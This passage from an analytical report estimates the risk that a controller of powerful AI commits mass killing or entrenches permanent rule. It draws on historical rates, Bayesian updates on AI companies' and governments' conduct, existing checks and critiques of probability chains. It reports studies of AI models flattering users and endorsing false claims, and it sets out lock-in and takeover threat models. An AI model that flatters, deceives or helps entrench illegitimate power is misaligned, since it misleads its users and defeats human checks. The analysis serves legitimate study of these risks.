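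Abundance makes mass death from greed less likely, if people survive until it arrives. It has little effect on whether the controller gives up power. It could make extreme suffering rarer, since fewer people would be poor or overworked, but it also greatly increases how much suffering one cruel controller would have the resources to inflict.

### Honest advice and flattery

Khrushchev believed false reports of meat deliveries from Ryazan, and Mao for a time believed false reports of record harvests, because officials feared giving them bad news. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could count the grain, notice that the reported figures were impossible and tell the ruler.

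Good advice would save lives without necessarily making catastrophic misuse less likely. If it prevents a famine that the ruler neither intended nor foresaw, the deaths it prevents would not have counted as misuse. Deaths do count if the adviser warns him and he continues anyway, much as Mao did after the Lushan conference. Better information does reduce misuse when the ruler is acting on a mistaken belief, such as that a minority is plotting against him. But it can also increase the risk of permanent rule, because he learns which of his subjects really are plotting.

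cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept an honest adviser at all. They have always wanted yes-men, he argues, and he cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what it does. This example is weaker than it looks. A ruler can want AI that never refuses an order and still want it to tell him the truth, much as a general wants obedient scouts with accurate reports.

Herd thinks flattery from very capable AI would mostly have to be deliberate. A ruler would need to ask the AI to soften its criticism, and would remember asking. Herd also argues that AI capable of superhuman strategy must be good at telling truth from fantasy. But an AI can work out the truth and still tell the ruler something more pleasant, as courtiers have done.

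Measurements suggest that AI models can develop *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, without anyone asking for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after users complained of absurd flattery. The company said it had given weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Later that year it reported that sycophantic replies in a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

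Independent tests have also found models agreeing with users when they shouldn't. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best performer, still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when it involved deceiving or harming someone. They also sided with the writer in about half of the personal disputes where human readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

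Cheng and colleagues also had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the model more and rated its answers higher. This is worrying for Herd's argument because a ruler could end up with a flattering model without asking for one, if his engineers train the next version to give the kind of answers he prefers.

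These results describe models from 2025 and earlier, which newer systems have replaced. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, developers can apparently reduce sycophancy when they try. But a controller, unlike an ordinary user, can retrain a model whose honesty annoys him. He might do so without any witnesses, whereas Mao had to purge his defence minister in front of the party leadership, who all knew what had happened.

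An honest AI adviser could also influence a ruler in ways that have little to do with facts. One reader of the debate pointed out that an AI might encourage its ruler to examine contradictions in his beliefs, or might truthfully tell him that he would be happier studying Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. The adviser's training would affect which subjects it raised. A king whose ministers quarrelled heard more than one view, but a controller who consulted a thousand copies of one model might hear the same mistake from all of them.

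On balance, AI advice probably reduces mass death somewhat, mainly by preventing blunders and panics. The size of the reduction is very uncertain because it depends on whether the ruler wants to hear the truth, and power has often made rulers less willing to hear it.

### Death, succession and borders

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined what would make a tyranny last. He noted that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't fall to popular revolts. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to total control. Contact with the outside world also weakened belief in the system, since even loyal officials could see that freer countries were richer.

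Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime could become stable if it solved the problem of succession and had no outside competition. He thought technology might help with succession through better surveillance, drugs or genetic methods for making people more obedient, and longer lives for leaders. A world government would remove outside competition by leaving no free neighbours to envy or flee to. He considered this outcome unlikely but dangerous enough that people should be wary of world government.

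AI could do what Caplan's technologies were meant to do, perhaps more completely. Surveillance used to require many informers and people to read their reports, but AI could watch everyone and read everything. *AI-enabled coups* points out that AI systems could also keep pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future, so he wouldn't have to live forever. Soviet leaders after Stalin could relax his policies because the state answered to them, but they couldn't have done so if the state had been run by AI that still followed his instructions.

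*AGI and Lock-in*, a longer analysis by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how instructions could survive for so long. Computers can store exact copies of an AI system and compare them, which is impossible with human minds. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being corrupted. If five copies check one another every year, and the majority overwrites any copy that disagrees, the majority will go wrong about once in 100,000 years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original training would be in all five, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

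Removing only one cause of a regime's end has a limited effect, because the others remain. The next table uses invented yearly chances for an ordinary tyranny: 3% that the ruler dies and his system ends with him, 3% that his supporters desert him, 0.9% that a revolt ends the regime, 1% that a foreign power defeats it, and 0.1% that it fails in some unforeseen way.

| Remaining causes | Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Chance of lasting a century |
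|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8% | 12.5 years | 0.02% |
| All except the ruler's death | 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| Foreign defeat and unforeseen failure | 1.1% | 91 years | 33% |
| Unforeseen failure only | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

A medical treatment that kept a dictator alive would add less than eight years to his regime's average duration, because his colleagues could still overthrow him. The regime becomes very durable only when AI has also replaced his supporters, suppressed revolts and removed foreign threats. Even then it would probably end one day, but it could last for centuries, and this report counts rule as permanent if the ruled have no means of ending it.

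Foreign armies could drive out Pol Pot and Idi Amin because neither man ruled everywhere. Victims could also flee abroad, as Protestants did under Louis XIV. *AI-enabled coups* argues that very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others, so a coup there might eventually give its leaders control of the world. It names the United States as the most likely country, and China as a possibility later. Rulers with that much control could cause human extinction, which past rulers could not do because none of them could reach everyone, and torture victims under them could no longer hope for escape or rescue.

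AI could make permanent rule less likely by making promises of amnesty more credible. Many rulers stay in office because they don't trust promises about what will happen to them afterwards. Augusto Pinochet left power with legal immunity in Chile and a seat in the senate for life, but British police arrested him in London in 1998. If both sides could trust an AI system to enforce an amnesty, a controller might be able to step down safely. But he would need to stop the next government from altering that system, and the public would need to know that he hadn't kept a secret way to take back control. It isn't clear that both are possible at once, and a controller who stays because he enjoys ruling wouldn't want the deal.

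### Which way each difference points

The ratings in the table are judgements of how likely each difference is to have the stated effect, assuming that someone controls powerful AI.

| Difference from past power | Direction | Outcome affected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soldiers or officials who can refuse | More likely | Permanent rule | High |
| No soldiers or officials who can refuse | More likely | Mass death | Medium |
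| No need for people's labour | More likely | Mass death | Medium |
| No supporters to pay or fear | Less likely | Mass death | Low |
| Enough wealth to provide for everyone | Less likely | Mass death | Medium in the long run, low at first |
| Enough wealth to indulge any cruelty | More likely | Extreme suffering | Medium |
| Honest advice | Less likely | Mass death | Low |
| Better knowledge of opponents | More likely | Permanent rule | High |
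| Instructions that outlast the ruler | More likely | Permanent rule | High |
| Reach over the whole world | More likely | Extinction, extreme suffering and permanent rule | Medium |
| Enforceable amnesties | Less likely | Permanent rule | Very low |

The differences between controlling AI and holding power in the past could make mass killing more or less likely. A little under 4% of the autocrats in the historical sample began a campaign that killed at least 50,000 people. A pessimist might think the odds triple when controllers no longer need people's labour or face people who can refuse orders, which raises the figure to 11%. An optimist might think that abundance and good advice cut the odds to a quarter, which lowers it to about 1%. Both views are consistent with the historical record, so the historical rate is neither a maximum nor a minimum for a controller of powerful AI.

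No past ruler has held power permanently, mostly because of limits that AI could remove. To estimate the risk of permanent rule, a forecaster can therefore learn more from how often rulers tried to keep power for life than from their eventual loss of it. AI's wider reach affects the risk of extinction only if a controller wants it, which past rulers apparently didn't.

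## What is known about today's likely controllers

Historical rates give the same estimate for every controller of a given type. A forecaster can adjust that estimate for a particular person, company or government based on what they have done. The most likely controllers today are the leaders of a few AI companies and of the American and Chinese governments, and lawsuits have made some of their private conduct public.

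### Weighing a piece of evidence

The *likelihood ratio* is the number by which a forecaster multiplies the prior odds. For the ruler who had shelled a town, it was three. It equals P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false).

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes the estimate, however striking it sounds. Nearly all tyrants have been ambitious, but nearly all founders of AI companies are too, so ambition is weak evidence that a founder would become a tyrant.

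The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. Most of the evidence on today's candidates is about how they treat limits on their own power, so it is mainly relevant to whether they would try to rule permanently, and much less to whether any of them would kill or torture people.

### Good behaviour under scrutiny

Someone who plans to abuse power later has a strong reason to behave well now, because he could lose his position if an abuse were exposed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a certain executive, given control of powerful AI, would keep it for good. She also guesses that 95% of executives who would give control back get through a year without an exposed abuse of power, compared with 90% of those who would keep it. A clean year then multiplies her odds that the executive would keep control by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers her estimate only from 60% to 59%.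 An exposed abuse multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.05, or 2, which raises her estimate from 60% to 75%.

Ten years of good behavior would lower the estimate to 47% if each year were independent evidence. But someone patient enough to behave well for one year will probably do so for ten, so the later years provide much less evidence than the first.

Good conduct is more informative when it required a sacrifice, or when the person didn't expect outsiders to hear about it. Private emails that become public years later in a lawsuit come closer to meeting the second condition, though the senders were still trying to impress or persuade someone.

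### The founders' emails

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they started negotiating over a for-profit company. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Elon Musk, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

On 20 September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they told him the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. According to a longer text of the email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*,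 he had asked to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear, and objected to a structure that would let Musk create one.

To see how far this should move an estimate, take the same 60% prior that a controller would keep power for good. Suppose half of the founders who would keep power would demand absolute control of their company at this stage, compared with a quarter of those who would give it back, since plenty of founders want control for ordinary business reasons. The demand is then twice as likely from a founder who would keep power. But the evidence for it is an email from people who were negotiating against Musk, published by the company he was suing. If there is a 20% chance that they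 would have written much the same thing without such a demand, the probability of the email is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, if the founder would keep power, and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 40%, if the founder would give it back.

| Evidence | Chance if he would keep control | Chance if he would give it back | Ratio | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He demanded absolute control | 50% | 25% | 2 | 75% |
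| His opponents wrote that he did | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 69% |

All of these inputs are guesses, but the result seems about right for this kind of evidence, which only modestly favours the view that Musk would hold on to control. His own explanation may have been sincere. According to OpenAI's earlier account of the split, he left because he thought Google needed a serious competitor and meant to build one himself. If that was his motive, he is less likely to want power for its own sake, but a controller who believes that only he can keep AI out of the wrong hands also has a reason never to give up control.

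In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust the judgements of Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. They also asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). These questions are too vague to justify a ratio much above 1. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced more specific testimony in 2026. Several witnesses, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The testimony counts slightly against Altman, though it came from people who had fallen out with him. It matters mostly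 because boards and auditors can't restrain a chief executive who misinforms them.

The exchange reflects fairly well on Brockman and Sutskever, but they were objecting to someone else being in charge, which is easier than turning down control themselves.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks when the Pentagon and Anthropic came to disagree about what it could be used for. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon about the use of its models. In contract talks, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance, which it considered a violation of Americans' rights, and fully autonomous weapons,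 for which it thought current models were too unreliable.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes what followed. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which had different outcomes.

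In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes an internal Pentagon memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

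An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might alter the model to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considers authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that these didn't matter. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

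On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are wider limits than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

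One hypothesis about the government is that these officials would try to remove other obstacles to their use of powerful AI. Their refusal to accept a supplier's conditions is weak evidence for this, because an army with no bad intentions would also dislike letting a company decide which missions its software may support. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own vendor. The retaliation is stronger evidence, because a government that only wanted a different product could have bought one without retaliating. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that seven other companies did agree to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable. As evidence against the hypothesis, federal agencies obeyed the court when it ruled against them. After Lin's first injunction in March, the government's purchasing agency put Anthropic back on its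 lists.

The evidence about Anthropic's leaders is harder to interpret. The company lost business by holding to the two limits, though less than the headlines suggested. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of the annual revenue rate Anthropic announced that February, and Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after the designation. But Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its leaders took a real risk by refusing, because they couldn't have known how far the government would go.

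But a chief executive who wanted to rule would also refuse to let a government direct his AI. Hegseth came close to this accusation when he told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic and shouldn't have sole say over what the military does. The limits Anthropic set are some evidence against it. A company seeking power would probably gain more by making itself indispensable to the army than by quarrelling with it over surveillance. The limits were also narrow. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* mentions that the military went on using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for the hypothesis that Anthropic's leaders would keep control permanently, it would lower a 60% estimate to 55%.

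### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group working on computer security. Three days later it disabled both to comply with an order from the US Department of Commerce.

The order was an export control that barred access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter didn't specify the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. This one essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws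 in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

That account comes from the party that lost its product, and the government hasn't published an equally detailed one. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the wider worry as misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The Commerce Department allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models.

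The order is weak evidence of anyone's intentions. A government that wanted to control AI for its own ends might have issued it, but so might a regulator alarmed by recent news of a jailbreak. The same government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so it may have meant the order as punishment, though Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. The order supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1 for the hypothesis that officials would abuse powerful AI.

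Anthropic's compliance is much better evidence about who the controller would be, because a chief executive doesn't control an AI system if officials can take it away from his customers in an afternoon. OpenAI was in a similar position. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, although Altman said he disliked having the government pick the customers. Both episodes should lead a forecaster to raise the probability that a government would be in control and lower the probability that a company would, but not to rule companies out. Anthropic obeyed because the government could have fined or prosecuted it, and a company whose AI gave it a decisive advantage over the state might no longer care about those penalties.

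### Promises to pause and to admit outsiders

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

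The change to the pledge is little evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders would misuse control (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because a well-meaning company might also reason that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. It is stronger evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 3, that the company will drop a voluntary limit once keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage to rivals. Three days later, Anthropic lost its government business because it wouldn't drop two other limits. The difference may be that the pledge restrained Anthropic itself, while the other two limits restrained a customer. A forecaster should give more weight to how a company treats limits on its own conduct, because the question is whether a controller of powerful AI would restrain himself.

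In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Such offers are very weak evidence of character, because both a sincere executive and a calculating one would make them when the public is alarmed. They would be stronger evidence if the evaluators could inspect unreleased models, publish without permission, and stay on after finding something embarrassing. Even then, the evaluators would mostly be collecting more evidence of good conduct under scrutiny.

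### Leaders who stayed or left

For heads of government, the most direct evidence on whether they would seek permanent rule is what they did when their terms were due to end. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Trump tried to reverse his 2020 election defeat through lawsuits and by pressing state officials and his vice president, and left office on schedule after they refused. Each record is evidence that the man would stay in power if he could, and it is stronger than any such evidence in the founders' emails. But many past rulers also stayed until something forced them out, so the prior probability was already high, which limits how much these records can raise it.

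Trump's first departure from office is evidence about the part of the basic formula that covers whether anyone stops a leader. Judges and officials stopped him, so a forecaster has to ask whether people like them could still do it.

### The checks that exist now

| Check | Binds a company's leaders | Binds a government that is the controller | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes, unless the chief executive holds most of the votes | No | Staff or owners who side with the chief executive |
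| Model rules against seizures of power | Until they retrain the model | Only if it uses such a model and can't retrain it | Retraining |
| Staff who can object | Yes | Yes, in the case of officials and soldiers | AI that does their work |
| White House Accord | Morally | No | A signatory's change of mind |
| State audit laws | Yes | No | Federal law that overrides them |
| Courts, legislatures and elections | Yes | Yes | A controller who ignores them |

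OpenAI's board used its main power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Meta's board could not do the same to Mark Zuckerberg, because he holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic has a separate trust with the power to choose most of its directors, but the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its new shareholders bought their shares to make money.

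*Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power, and an equivalent OpenAI document rules out helping with mass surveillance or persecution. However, Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, so a specialised model for a government could follow different rules. The appeals court's ruling also lets the Pentagon treat built-in refusals as a security risk, so the more reliably a model would refuse an official's improper order, the stronger the government's case for buying a different one.

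Staff can check a company's leaders by objecting in public, leaking documents or resigning. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The founders' emails contain a good argument for why the check from staff may not last. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was really on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Engineers have leverage over the company while it needs them to build the next model, but they lose that leverage if the current model can build it.

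Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the promises in court, and Trump said he would choose the person to oversee them. The accord may improve the companies' habits, but it does not restrain a president.

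State audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are legally binding, so a company can't withdraw when a competitor gets ahead. But American states generally have no authority over the federal government's own operations, so these laws can't constrain a federal controller. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Both the state laws and the EU Act regulate companies as sellers of AI, and would leave much of the risk unaddressed if the most dangerous user were a government.

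A government that is itself the controller answers only to courts, legislatures, voters and its own employees. In the Anthropic cases, American courts did check the government, but slowly. Lin took four weeks to block the first designation temporarily and six months to strike it down, and the Pentagon had a second statute to fall back on. Someone with powerful AI might finish taking over in less time than that. Courts also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. Georgia and President Jackson, for example, did nothing to enforce a ruling in the Cherokee's favor.

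### Whether the checks would hold together

A check should lower the estimate only to the extent that it would still work once the AI is powerful. 80,000 Hours points out that current checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour, where capabilities are much more evenly spread. It also warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. For example, an annual audit may protect very well against a careless company but hardly at all against a controller who can dismiss the auditor.

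Counting the checks on a controller can be badly misleading, because a single event may defeat several at once. If four checks each have a 50% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of an event that defeats them all, such as the arrival of AI that lets the controller do without his staff and ignore the courts. If each check still has a 50% chance of failing overall, the chance that all four fail is about 30%. Adding a fifth such check would halve the 6% figure but hardly change the 30% one.

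A government takeover of a leading laboratory would be such an event. The board would lose its authority, and officials could replace the staff, retrain the model and classify whatever the auditors had found. The voluntary accord would lapse in practice, and state law wouldn't apply. Only the courts, the legislature and the voters could then restrain the government, and they would have to act while they could still make it obey.

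## Putting the estimate together

Published probabilities for this kind of catastrophe run from 0.003% to 25%, and hardly any two of them answer the same question.

### The published numbers

Herd puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10% if one person controls superhuman AI and keeps control for as long as he likes. Herd is mainly thinking of what a truly horrible person would do with absolute power, and counts kind permanent rule as a good outcome. Herd also guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards others in general. If the share is 1%, the selection formula gives the same 1% to 10% range as *k* rises from 1 to 11.

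Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, and he repeated the figure in a post for Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes some of his conditional estimates. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease during the next thousand years, and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state.

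Stephen Clare's own estimate in that profile is 0.3% over roughly the next century. In an earlier edition, 80,000 Hours called the risk much lower than Caplan's 5%, but described his event as "perpetual totalitarianism", when he had asked only about totalitarianism lasting a thousand years. His 5% also covers the next thousand years rather than a century. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5% a century, which is close to the current profile's 0.3%.

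Clare's original figure was far lower, and Althaus replied to it in *David Althaus's Shortform*. He thinks there is perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial fraction of the universe and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely.

| Whose figure | Event | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herd | Very bad outcome | One person controls superhuman AI | As long as he likes | 1–10% |
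| Caplan | Totalitarian world government lasting 1,000 years or more | None | Starts within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Caplan | The same | Only one country is left | The same | 25% |
| Clare, original | Totalitarian state entrenched for ever | None | No limit | 0.003% |
| Clare, current | Stable totalitarianism | None | About a century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | Vast, endless suffering under a regime that holds part of the universe | None | No limit | Perhaps over 1% |

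Only Herd assumes that a person already has control. Of the others, Caplan's 25% comes closest, because it assumes a single world government, which would have no outside rivals but might still have courts and elections. The unconditional figures include the chance that anyone gains control at all, so they would be low even if every controller were certain to misuse AI.

Other sources help little with the estimate. The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration gives no probability for it. Martin rates expansionist totalitarianism low for plausibility and moderate to high for severity, and considers war the bigger threat, but his underlying scores run from 1 to 10 and can't be converted into probabilities. In the 2019 expert survey he drew on, the medians put about 40% on war, misuse and "other" scenarios. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe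 and divide the probability among possible causes, so the 40% isn't an estimate of how likely any of them is. In a larger 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than half of 2,778 AI researchers thought authoritarian control through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. This doesn't give a probability either, because people can be very concerned about a 1% risk.

### Clare's chain

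Clare reached his original figure by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 10% chance that somebody invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents it first (or that the first state to invent it turns totalitarian), and a 1% chance that this state entrenches its rule forever. The product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000, which he rounded to 1 in 30,000.

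The last factor was the easiest to dispute. A state might well have an even chance of lasting if it had a decisive edge over everyone else, obedient AI soldiers, and AI officials that never die. Changing this factor from 1% to 50% raises the result to 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

His first step already establishes a controller, so the conditional probability is the product of the other two steps, 3% × 1%, or 0.03%. Raising the last factor to 50% gives only 1.5%. The result stays low because the chain treats the other 97% of cases as safe. But a chief executive or an elected president with a decisive edge might refuse to give it up, even if they had never run a totalitarian state. Readers of the article asked whether such a regime could begin as a democracy or a corporation, and it clearly could.

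The current version of the profile has a different chain:

25% (technology makes entrenchment possible) × 25% (someone tries) × 5% (he gains a decisive advantage and succeeds) = 0.3%

This is about a hundred times the original figure. The biggest change is in the middle factor, which now covers any leader or group that tries. The last factor now includes the chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which makes the conditional probability hard to recover. If someone who tries has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, once he has it, a 50% chance of entrenching his rule, the last factor is 5%. A reader could therefore accept the profile's reassuring 0.3% and still believe that a controller who wants permanent rule has a 50% chance of getting it.

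### Althaus's objection

Clare's estimate of the chance of success is low partly because he expects other countries to work against a totalitarian superpower, which would be bad for all of them. Althaus doubts this, because autocracies often cooperate. Germany, Italy and Japan did so in the Second World War, and he thinks Russia, China, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea have formed a loose alliance. Such regimes account for perhaps 20% to 25% of the world economy. If they never reform, and nobody is willing to make the sacrifices needed to remove them, a naive extrapolation suggests they will control a similar share of the future.

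Althaus agrees that one regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, so his figure and Clare's can both be right. He cares more about control of a smaller share because he is mainly worried about suffering. A fanatic who rules a tenth of the universe and wants to punish unbelievers could cause enormous suffering. In his pilot survey, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't exist. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which he co-wrote, focuses on fanatics for much the same reason.

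The argument about alliances is weaker than the argument about shares. Hitler and Stalin made a pact in 1939, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. Autocrats who help one another against democracies have no obvious reason to let one of them dominate the rest. Althaus could still be right about shares even if autocrats don't help one another, as long as each is too strong for the others to remove. Nuclear weapons may already have made some of them that strong. His extrapolation from today's economy is much less reliable. It assumes that regimes never change, and he offers it only as a naive starting point.

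Clare's profile now includes a scenario close to Althaus's. In one of its four routes to stable totalitarianism, a government entrenches itself in a large country. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the calculation still requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which such a government wouldn't need because it could buy, copy or steal the technology after others had invented it.

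### Faults of multiplied chains

The mismatch between the four routes and the calculation is an example of a common fault. A chain gives the probability of one path, and people then quote it as the probability of the destination. If four routes each had a 0.3% chance and never overlapped, the total would be 1.2%. Definitions can exclude routes too. One reader of a forum copy of the profile, *Stable totalitarianism*, pointed out that the definition may not cover a state that gave millions of people some freedom while mistreating 95% of humanity. (Adding up routes has the opposite bias, because a long list tends to include the same event under several names.)

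Each factor is hard to estimate because it is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%.

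The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there are three steps, each with a 10% chance overall, and multiplying them gives 0.1%. Now suppose that all three depend on how abruptly AI improves. There is a 10% chance that it improves abruptly, in which case each step has a 70% chance. There is a 90% chance that it improves gradually, in which case each step has a 3.3% chance. Each step still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of all three is now 3.4%, 34 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the abrupt case.

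Single numbers also don't show how unsure the forecaster is. Someone might write 1% for Clare's last factor while thinking that 50% is just as plausible. The average of the two is 25.5%, and using it in the chain raises the result to 0.077%, about 25 times the original. A forecaster who isn't sure of a factor should enter her average. When the first figure that comes to mind is small, the average is often much higher.

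Specifying a chain carefully doesn't make people agree. Joseph Carlsmith's report divided the risk of an AI takeover into six steps, and reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. His question wasn't about human misuse, but the exercise shows the main benefit of a chain, which is that two people can find the step they disagree about. Clare's critics, for example, could point to the 1% because he had written it down.

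### Averaging the reference classes

Historical rates avoid some of these faults, since a count of rulers who killed includes all of them, however they came to do it. But a forecaster then has to reconcile several rates. Suppose she wants the probability that a controller will cause at least 50,000 civilian deaths within twenty years, and considers three reference classes.

Autocrats began campaigns of that size at a rate of about 0.5% a year, which comes to 9.5% over twenty years. At least six in ten colonial powers killed tens of thousands of civilians between 1890 and 1935. Spread evenly over those 45 years, that is about 2% a year, or 33% over twenty years. For elected heads of government, she guesses 0.5%.

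The table compares the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and a mixture weighted by how likely she thinks each class is to be the right guide. Her weights are 60% for autocrats, 25% for elected leaders and 15% for colonial powers. The last column shows the results if she lowers her guess for elected leaders to 0.005%.

| Method | Elected leaders at 0.5% | Elected leaders at 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
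| Arithmetic mean | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Weighted mixture | 10.9% | 10.7% |

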